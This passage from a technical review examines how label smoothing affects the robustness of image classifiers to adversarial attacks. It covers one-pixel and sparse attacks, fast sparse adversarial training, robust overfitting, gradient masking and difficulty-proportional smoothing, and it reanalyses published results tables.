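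| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 3.93 | 7.63 | 10.43 | 1.32 | 2.56 | 1.88 |
| FaceScrub, ResNeXt-50 | 3.54 | 7.79 | 9.74 | 1.08 | 3.04 | 2.14 |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-121 | 3.83 | 5.44 | 9.61 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.74 |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 6.49 | 20.67 | 20.67 | 1.60 | 7.72 | 4.26 |
| CelebA, ResNeXt-50 | 6.29 | 18.88 | 20.07 | 1.56 | 6.73 | 4.86 |
| CelebA, DenseNet-121 | 8.22 | 15.78 | 15.65 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 2.13 |

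On the FaceScrub ResNet-152, the attack raised the error rate by about 2.6 percentage points with hard labels, 1.9 with negative smoothing and 1.3 with positive smoothing. Negative smoothing has the highest attack success rate, 10.43% against 7.63% for hard labels, because that rate includes images the network misclassifies without the attack, which make up 8.55% of the images for the negatively smoothed network.

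After this correction, positive smoothing has the lowest figure on all six networks. Negative smoothing does better than hard labels on both ResNets and both ResNeXts, but worse on the two DenseNets. Dividing each figure by the network's clean accuracy gives the attack's success rate on initially correct images and does not change the order.

The correction again assumes that images the network already misclassified count as successes. The one-pixel results support this assumption. Without it, Struppek and colleagues' very short search would have fooled the CelebA ResNet-152 on 20.67% of correctly classified images. That is hard to believe, because Su and colleagues achieved a lower rate on AlexNet with thousands of evaluations per image.

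*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) avoids this ambiguity by counting only attacks on correctly classified images. Su and colleagues must also have excluded AlexNet's existing mistakes from their 16.04% success rate, since the network misclassifies about 43% of images without an attack.

Some of the corrected differences are very small. The spacing of the published targeted rates suggests that each network was tested on roughly 3,800 images for FaceScrub and 3,000 for CelebA. If so, hard labels and negative smoothing differ by about 26 images on the FaceScrub ResNet-152 and nine on the CelebA DenseNet-121. The difference on the CelebA ResNet-152 is about 100 images, which is harder to attribute to chance, although another training run could give a different result.

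Positive smoothing's advantage may partly reflect its higher accuracy. A single pixel is most likely to change the answer when an image is close to a decision boundary, and a more accurate network may put fewer images there. On the FaceScrub ResNet-152, the attack raised the error by about half with both hard labels and α = 0.1. Accuracy can't explain the whole advantage, though, because on the CelebA ResNet-152 the attack raised the error by 60% with hard labels and by 33% with α = 0.1.

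### About 100 tries per image

Struppek and colleagues used a population of ten and ten steps, which allows only about 100 evaluations per image. Their images have 50,176 pixels, so the search could try at most about 0.2% of the positions, usually with a single colour each. Su and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 evaluations. The smaller settings match the defaults in torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, so Struppek and colleagues may have used those defaults.

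With so few generations, differential evolution has little time to improve its candidates, and the attack is not much better than trying random pixels. The attack is also a poor test for saturation because the search barely uses the network's probabilities. A network whose probabilities give the search no guidance may therefore look no more robust than one whose probabilities are informative.

The targeted version is even less informative. Its success rate was between 0.00% and 0.08% on all 18 networks, which is probably no more than three images per network, too few to compare smoothing factors.

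A more informative test would use Su and colleagues' original settings, include only correctly classified images, and rank the candidates by margin. Even then, it would measure robustness only to single-pixel changes, and many images may have adversarial examples that require changing five or twenty pixels.

### What stronger sparse attacks need from the model

Sparse attacks face a harder search than PGD because they must choose which pixels to change as well as how to change them. The permitted images also don't form a convex set. If one permitted image differs from the original in ten pixels and another differs in ten other pixels, a point halfway between them differs in twenty and breaks a ten-pixel limit. Several attacks deal with this in different ways:

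- SparseFool needs gradients. It adapts DeepFool to look for a few colour values that carry the image across the decision boundary.
- Sparse-RS needs only the model's outputs. As Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, explain, it takes a limit on the number of pixels and a time budget, then searches at random for a set of pixels whose change causes a misclassification.
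- Sparse PGD needs gradients, which it uses to adjust both the choice of pixels and their colours.
- σ-zero also needs gradients. The number of changed values jumps from one whole number to the next, so σ-zero replaces it with a smooth approximation that it can minimise step by step.

Saturation could hinder any of the four attacks whose loss depends on the true class's probability instead of the margin. Struppek and colleagues tested none of the four on their networks.

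### Soft labels in sparse adversarial training

Soft labels can help in a different way when a network also trains on sparsely perturbed images. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) studied how to speed up this training. The strongest earlier methods ran 20 steps of sparse PGD for every training update. Cutting this to one step saves a great deal of time but can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the weak training attack but remains vulnerable to stronger ones.

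Sparse-AutoAttack tests robustness by combining the strongest gradient-based and gradient-free sparse attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 20 pixels, a network trained with a 20-step attack had 36.2% accuracy under this test, while a network trained with the one-step version of that attack had 0.0%.

The one-step attack used in training failed because it perturbed the wrong pixels. One network classified 77.5% of clean images correctly, but 90.4% of images perturbed by this attack. Weakening the perturbations by various amounts never lowered accuracy below 69.1%. Sparse-AutoAttack changed almost none of the same pixels and fooled the network every time.

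#### Why the sparse loss surface is rough

Adversarial training updates the network's weights to lower the loss on the worst perturbation within the budget. A slight change in the weights may move the worst perturbation to a completely different set of pixels, which abruptly changes the gradient used for training.

Zhong and colleagues put a limit on this change. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two sets of weights, and δ₁ and δ₂ the worst perturbations for each. If the logits and their gradients change at bounded rates, then

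‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4C

where L is the loss on the worst perturbation, A and B limit how fast the logits' gradients change with the weights and the image, and C limits how fast the logits change with the weights. The first term shrinks to zero as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the other two need not, so the gradient can jump.

Two sparse perturbations can be much farther apart in L1 distance than two perturbations within a small L∞ budget. With colour values from 0 to 1 and a training budget of 120 pixels, each sparse perturbation can change 360 colour values by up to 1, so two that change different pixels can differ by up to 720 in total. For a CIFAR-10 image under an L∞ budget of 8/255, the maximum is about 193, even though every value may change.

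The measured difference was much larger than these limits suggest. Zhong and colleagues compared the training gradients produced by a one-step attack and one with many more steps. The average distance between the two gradients was 15.8 when the attacks could change one pixel, and less than 0.001 for the L∞ attack and two other non-sparse attacks.

These gradients are taken with respect to the weights, not the image, so the roughness makes training harder. The local optima around Fu and colleagues' smoothed network, by contrast, hindered attacks after training had finished.

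#### Two ways to smooth it

Soft labels limit how quickly the loss can change with the weights. Zhong and colleagues bound this rate by 2C times the sum of the label values of the classes whose probability rises between two sets of weights. This sum can be 1 with a one-hot label but must be less than 1 with a soft label, because the probabilities add up to 1 and cannot all rise together.

The improvement in the bound can be tiny. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the sum is still 0.99 if only one wrong class loses probability. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a small fixed smoothing factor helps much in practice. Soft labels also don't reduce the jumps in the gradient.

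For those jumps, Zhong and colleagues used a trade-off loss that mixes clean and perturbed images:

(1 − λ) × clean loss + λ × adversarial loss

The clean loss doesn't depend on a perturbation, so it doesn't jump when the worst perturbation moves. In the bound above, B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ becomes λB‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ and 4C becomes 2(1 + λ)C. With λ = 0.75, the value in their experiments, the first of these terms falls by a quarter and the second falls from 4C to 3.5C. A smaller λ would smooth the loss further but put less weight on resisting attacks.

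#### Adaptive labels and fixed smoothing

The soft labels that worked best were not the fixed labels of ordinary label smoothing. One method, self-adaptive training, starts with one-hot labels and later mixes in the network's own predictions. Zhong and colleagues switched this on halfway through training and used

new label = 0.9 × old label + 0.1 × current prediction

Suppose a dog picture has the label (1, 0, 0) for dog, cat and deer, and the network predicts (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). Self-adaptive training changes the label to (0.970, 0.025, 0.005), with more weight on cat than deer because the picture looks more like a cat. Fixed smoothing with α = 0.1 gives every dog picture a label of about (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) throughout training. Self-adaptive training also gives less weight to images whose labels have become less certain, so its benefits may not come from the labels alone.

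The other method was TRADES, which uses the network's prediction for the clean image as a soft label for the perturbed image. A fixed label doesn't link the predictions for the two images in this way.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Sparse-AutoAttack after one-step training. One TRADES row uses cross-entropy as the loss for creating the training perturbations, and the other uses the difference between the predictions for the clean and perturbed images. The last column shows results with random noise added to the training images.

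| One-step training | Alone | With self-adaptive labels | With self-adaptive labels and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed images only | 0.0% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| TRADES, cross-entropy | 31.0% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| TRADES, prediction difference | 55.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

Self-adaptive labels prevented catastrophic overfitting even without the trade-off loss, which had little effect by itself. Zhong and colleagues also tried ordinary label smoothing and tuned its settings, but robust accuracy remained 0.0%. They call their best combination Fast-LS-l₀, where "LS" stands for loss smoothing, not label smoothing.

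This combination reached 63.0% after 50 minutes of training. A network trained with 20-step TRADES, self-adaptive labels and noise reached 65.5% but took more than five hours. The gap was similar on CIFAR-100, with 52.2% against 55.3% under a ten-pixel limit. It was wider on a traffic-sign dataset with a 12-pixel limit, where the better of the two one-step TRADES versions kept 67.8% and the best 20-step method kept 77.6%.

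Beliaev and colleagues reported in 2022 that adversarial training alone did not protect networks against sparse attacks. They added a step called truncation to the first layer, in which each neuron drops the largest and smallest products of its inputs and weights before summing the rest. This limits the influence of a few extreme pixels. The later results show that adversarial training can give substantial protection on CIFAR-10 without truncation if the training attack or the loss is good enough.

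The evaluation also shows why a gradient-based sparse attack isn't enough by itself. The table compares CIFAR-10 accuracy under Sparse-RS with accuracy under the more successful of two versions of sparse PGD, with both attacks limited to 20 pixels.

| Training | Clean | Sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step, perturbed images only | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
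| 20-step TRADES | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| 20-step TRADES, adaptive labels and noise | 82.2% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| One-step TRADES, adaptive labels and noise | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

The first network appeared more than twice as robust under Sparse PGD as under Sparse-RS. This may be a sign of gradient masking, although the difficulty of using gradients to choose pixels may also contribute. The gap is much smaller for the networks trained with adaptive labels and noise. On the last network, Sparse-AutoAttack fooled more images than either attack did alone, so each kind of attack found some adversarial examples that the other missed.

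## Label smoothing inside adversarial training

Because adversarial training already makes a network resist attacks, researchers use label smoothing there mainly to stop the network from fitting the perturbed training images too closely. They usually make these images with about ten steps of PGD. They can use the smoothed label for both the attack and the weight update, or only for the weight update.

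### Memorised labels and robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test data falls late in training while robust accuracy on the training data keeps rising. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 47.8% in epoch 108 and ended at 42.5%.

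Memorised labels seem to be one cause. A network memorises a label when it learns the label of one training image from details that don't help it classify other images. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) traced this to the hardest images, which they identified by how often a network misclassified them during training.

One network was adversarially trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and another on all but the 5,000 hardest. Robust accuracy on those 5,000 images was up to 100% for the first network and 0% for the second. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still classified many of those images correctly under attack.

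Another test used only 10,000 training images. Ordinary training worked about equally well on the hardest images (77.60% clean accuracy) and the easiest (78.46%). Adversarial training gave 39.56% robust accuracy on the easiest images but only 8.68% on the hardest, which is worse than guessing among ten classes.

Training on the hardest images can reduce robustness. Removing 10,000 of them raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, although clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels lowered final robust accuracy only from 46.07% to 45.67%, so their correct labels contributed almost nothing to robustness.

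Smoothing removes the pressure towards full confidence on such images, which should leave the network less reason to memorise them.

### The same smoothing for every image

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) varied the smoothing factor in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack and under ten-step PGD with five restarts. According to Naseer and colleagues' summary of the results, moderate smoothing improved robustness, but excessive smoothing could reduce it. Pang and colleagues evaluated each network at the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy, so their comparison mostly leaves out the decline in robust accuracy late in training that smoothing might prevent.

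Naseer and colleagues' own results suggest that even strong smoothing makes little difference. The table compares the robust accuracy of models trained with hard labels and models trained with α ≈ 0.56 (about 0.51 on CIFAR-100), under the guided attack described in the next part.

| Dataset and training method | Hard labels | Strong smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 44.0% | 44.7% |
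| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 52.8% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training | 23.0% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 25.1% | 25.4% |
| SVHN, standard adversarial training | 46.0% | 46.3% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 55.0% | 55.9% |

Accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 with TRADES but rose slightly in the other five comparisons. The paper cites the fall as evidence that strong smoothing can reduce robustness. But no change reached one percentage point, and differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

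### How one-step training can hide weaknesses

Smoothing can still cause gradient masking if the training attack is weak. To show this, Naseer and colleagues designed a deliberately flawed method called Mask-AT:

1. Add random noise to each colour value, up to η times the perturbation budget.
2. Take one FGSM step from the noisy image.
3. Clip the result back to within the budget of the original image.
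4. Train on that image with a smoothed label.

With η = 6 and a budget of 8, the noise can reach 48 units in either direction. If the FGSM step is 8 units, any value that the noise moves by more than 16 units ends up at the edge of the budget whichever way the gradient points. The noise moves about two thirds of the values that far, so the perturbation is mostly random noise. Mask-AT therefore resembles the combination of smoothing and Gaussian noise that Shafahi and colleagues proposed as a replacement for adversarial training.

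Without smoothing, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a single attack step had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Raising the smoothing parameter α to about 0.83 increased this to about 75%, with no other change to the training. Using ten attack steps in training instead of one removed most of the gradient masking.

They then ran their guided attack on Mask-AT, using a surrogate network without gradient masking. The attack multiplies the target network's normalised logits by the surrogate's before computing the cross-entropy, so the surrogate influences which classes matter most. It also adds a term to the loss that pushes the target's logits towards the surrogate's logits for the perturbed image and away from the target's own logits for the clean image. Unlike a transfer attack, it still uses the target's gradients.

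The next table covers WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with smoothed labels. Feature scattering and adversarial vertex mixup are published defences that also use strong smoothing. The PGD attacks took 100 steps and the guided attack took 50.

| Training method | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-AT | 93.4% | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 68.6% | 60.6% | 40.9% |
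| Adversarial vertex mixup | 93.2% | 70.4% | 59.7% | 46.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 86.2% | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| TRADES | 86.0% | 53.1% | 52.0% | 51.9% |

The masking shows in the gap between accuracy under PGD and under the guided attack, which is 43 percentage points for Mask-AT but only about 2 for standard adversarial training and 1 for TRADES. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered Mask-AT's accuracy only from 74.5% to 72.9%, so longer runs do little to reveal the masking. Naseer and colleagues also note that the two published defences generally pass the usual checks, such as whether iterative attacks beat one-step attacks.

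Even the 29.7% figure may overstate Mask-AT's robustness, because the guided attack was still improving with more steps. Accuracy was 41.2% after 10 steps and 34.7% after 20. On CIFAR-100, Mask-AT kept 39.5% accuracy under PGD but 1.6% under the guided attack.

Naseer and colleagues attribute the masking to smaller training gradients, which they say produce a smooth loss surface only close to the training images. The case study is better evidence for a link between smoothing and masking than for this explanation. Once the network is more confident than the smoothed label, smoothing can make the gradient larger than it would be with a hard label.

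### Softer labels for harder images

If memorisation mainly affects the hardest images, smoothing every label equally is wasteful. Lee and colleagues tested this by smoothing the labels of only part of the CIFAR-10 training set, with α ≈ 0.11. Robust accuracy rose when they smoothed the hardest images and fell when they smoothed the easiest.

Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing, avoids having to choose a cutoff between hard and easy. It trains with hard labels for 90 epochs and records how often the network misclassifies each clean image. It then rescales these difficulty scores to run from 0 to 1 and gives each image its own smoothing factor:

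α for the image = α for the hardest image × difficulty

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, α was about 0.56 for the hardest image, so its true class had a target of 0.5. An image with a difficulty of 0.5 had a true-class target of 0.75, and the easiest image kept its one-hot label. On SVHN, the hardest image had α = 1, so every class had the same target and the label contained no information about the right answer.

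Lee and colleagues support the method with a theorem that the best amount of smoothing grows in proportion to an image's difficulty. The proof is less convincing than the experiments because the quantity it minimises changes linearly with each label's softness, so the minimum should lie at one end of the permitted range. That would favour a cutoff between hard and easy images, which the method is meant to avoid.

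The next table shows robust accuracy for WideResNet-28-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack is adaptive auto attack (A³), the strongest one tested, which adapts its random starting points as it runs and stops attacking images it is unlikely to fool. The uniform and proportional methods used roughly the same average amount of smoothing.

| Dataset and training method | Hard labels | Uniform smoothing | Proportional smoothing |
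|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 51.80% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.08% | 54.02% | 55.19% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 27.36% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.05% | 27.83% | 29.68% |
| SVHN, standard | 35.20% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 47.46% | 46.37% | 49.05% |
| STL-10, standard | 33.12% | 32.05% | 34.75% |
| STL-10, TRADES | 33.16% | 33.99% | 36.06% |

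Uniform smoothing helped in four of the eight comparisons and hurt in the other four. Proportional smoothing helped in all eight, by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points in seven and by 6.8 points in the eighth, standard training on SVHN. Clean accuracy usually changed by less than one point.

The SVHN result needs more caution than the others. Proportional smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%, more than three times the 6.8-point gain under A³. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like gradient masking, which they had tried to reduce by using smoothed labels for the weight updates but not for the training attack. They take the gain under A³ as real, but an even stronger attack might reduce it.

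CIFAR-10 shows no such discrepancy: the gain with standard training was 2.0 points under PGD and 2.2 under A³. By contrast, the 75% PGD accuracy that Fu and colleagues obtained from smoothing alone fell almost to zero under their strongest attack. Smoothing produces much smaller gains inside adversarial training, but far more of the gain remains under a stronger attack.

#### Earlier adaptive labels

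Several earlier methods also adapted the labels to individual images. One is self-adaptive training, which also helped against sparse attacks. Temporal ensembling uses a running average of the network's predictions. Another method combines knowledge distillation with stochastic weight averaging, which averages a network's weights over part of its training. Lee and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10:

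| Method | Clean | PGD | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% |
| Self-adaptive training | 86.94% | 57.52% | 52.94% |
| Temporal ensembling | 85.83% | 58.31% | 52.84% |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 88.28% | 57.93% | 53.49% |
| Proportional smoothing | 86.17% | 58.14% | 53.98% |
| Proportional smoothing and weight averaging | 87.14% | 60.07% | 55.91% |

Proportional smoothing beat the best earlier method by only half a point under A³, and the earlier method had higher clean accuracy. Adding weight averaging to proportional smoothing gained almost two more points, nearly as much as proportional smoothing had gained over hard labels.

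The benefit also shrinks when the rest of the training is stronger. Adversarial weight perturbation trains the network to withstand small changes to its weights as well as to the images. Adding proportional smoothing to this method raised accuracy under A³ from 55.54% to 56.09%. Adding it to a method that uses extra unlabelled images raised accuracy from 57.26% to 57.81%.

### Features that classes share

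Wei, Guo and Wang propose another explanation for why soft labels help. Some features belong to one class, while others are common to several. Wheels, for example, appear on both automobiles and trucks, so they help to tell an automobile from a bird or a frog but not from a truck.

A network that relies on wheels to recognize automobiles also raises the truck logit when given an image of an automobile, which adds to the loss under a one-hot label. Early in adversarial training, the loss is large and using such shared features still reduces it. Later, the network can reduce the training loss further only by relying more on features specific to one class, and its robust accuracy on new images falls.

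To measure this, Wei and colleagues took the penultimate-layer features of adversarial test images and multiplied each one by its weight in the true class's logit. They averaged the results for each class, computed the cosine similarity between each pair of classes, and added up the positive values. The total was 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint and 9.0 at the end of training. Over the 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the average similarity fell from about 0.28 to 0.10.

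With a larger budget of 16/255, the total peaked at only 17.5 and fell to 8.4, while robust accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points instead of 5.3. The network had learned fewer shared features to begin with, so it had fewer to lose. These results show that shared features and robustness fall together, but not that losing the features causes the drop in robustness.

#### A three-class example

Wei and colleagues also analysed a linear classifier with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. When a feature is present, its mean is μ and its standard deviation is σ. An attacker can shift every feature by up to ε.

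With hard labels, the classifier uses the shared features only if ε is below a threshold, which works out at

(μ − σ/√π) / 2

It uses each class's own feature for any ε below μ/2. The shared features have a lower threshold because the loss counts only the strongest rival class, the one against which they help least.

If μ and σ are both 1, the threshold is about 0.22 with hard labels and 0.27 with α = 0.15. At ε = 0.25, the classifier with hard labels ignores the shared features, and the true class stays ahead of a given rival under attack 69.1% of the time. Smoothing gives the shared features a small weight and raises this to 70.7%, but equal weights for both kinds of feature would raise it to 76.0%.

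The example may favour smoothing. Its smoothing term directly rewards higher logits for the wrong classes, and in this model only the shared features can raise those logits on average. The example also treats all pairs of classes as equally similar, whereas in real data an automobile looks more like a truck than like a frog.

Uniform smoothing removes information about which classes an image resembles, as Müller and colleagues found in ordinary training. In distillation, a teacher network can keep this information, for example by giving a truck more weight than a frog in the label for an automobile. Wei and colleagues used this kind of distillation in their soft-label experiments and found little difference in shared features between the best and last checkpoints. The shared-feature account therefore supports distillation more strongly than it supports uniform smoothing.

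### Different softness for different classes

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow these differences by giving sharper labels to the classes that are hardest for a network to classify (*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*).

The first experiment compared two ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. One used α ≈ 0.22 for every class, and the other used about 0.06 for hard classes and 0.39 for easy ones. Under PGD, the second model's accuracy was higher on the two hardest classes, rising from 24.2% to 30.2% on one and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the other, while average accuracy stayed at about 52%.

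The full method distills from a robust teacher and adjusts a separate temperature for each class. If the student's loss on a class is above average, the method lowers that class's temperature, which sharpens the teacher's labels. For the earlier picture of a dog, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the dog's share of the label is 0.67 at a temperature of 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.40 at 5.

Zhao and colleagues based the method on RSLAD, an earlier distillation method that doesn't adjust the temperature by class. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the strongest attack they used.

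| Training method | ResNet-18, average | ResNet-18, worst class | MobileNet-v2, average | MobileNet-v2, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.44% | 16.80% | 44.38% | 18.50% |
| TRADES | 48.17% | 25.90% | 46.25% | 22.10% |
| RSLAD | 51.25% | 25.50% | 50.67% | 23.90% |
| Class-dependent temperatures | 50.25% | 31.00% | 48.71% | 30.30% |

Class-dependent temperatures redistribute robustness between classes but do not increase it overall. Compared with RSLAD, they raised accuracy on the worst class by 5.5 and 6.4 percentage points but lowered average accuracy by 1.0 and 2.0 points. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where a ResNet-18's accuracy on the worst tenth of classes rose from 3.7% to 5.6% while its average fell from 26.46% to 25.39%.

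Zhao and colleagues sharpen the labels of hard classes, whereas Lee and colleagues soften the labels of hard images. Both approaches can work because they have different aims. A hard class contains many images that a network can learn from, and sharper labels penalise mistakes on them more heavily. Within any class, a few images may be so unusual that the network can only memorise them. But a hard class probably contains more of these images, so proportional smoothing might improve average robustness while reducing robustness in the worst class. This is a reason to check accuracy class by class when using it.

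### What a negative factor would change

These methods all make labels softer, and the reasons they help suggest that negative smoothing would harm adversarial training. Negative smoothing constantly rewards wider margins, which would make the network more likely to memorise the hardest images. In the three-class example, α = −0.05 would lower the threshold for using shared features from about 0.22 to 0.20.

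A negative factor could also weaken the training attack. If the margins became wide enough for the cross-entropy gradient to round to zero, the attack would barely change the images, and the network would in effect train on clean images. Adversarial training normally keeps the margins small, so this may not happen with a mild factor. An experiment could guard against it by using a margin loss for the training attack and recording how many gradient entries are zero. It should also compare the best and last checkpoints, since a negative factor that encourages memorisation would probably cause the most harm late in training.
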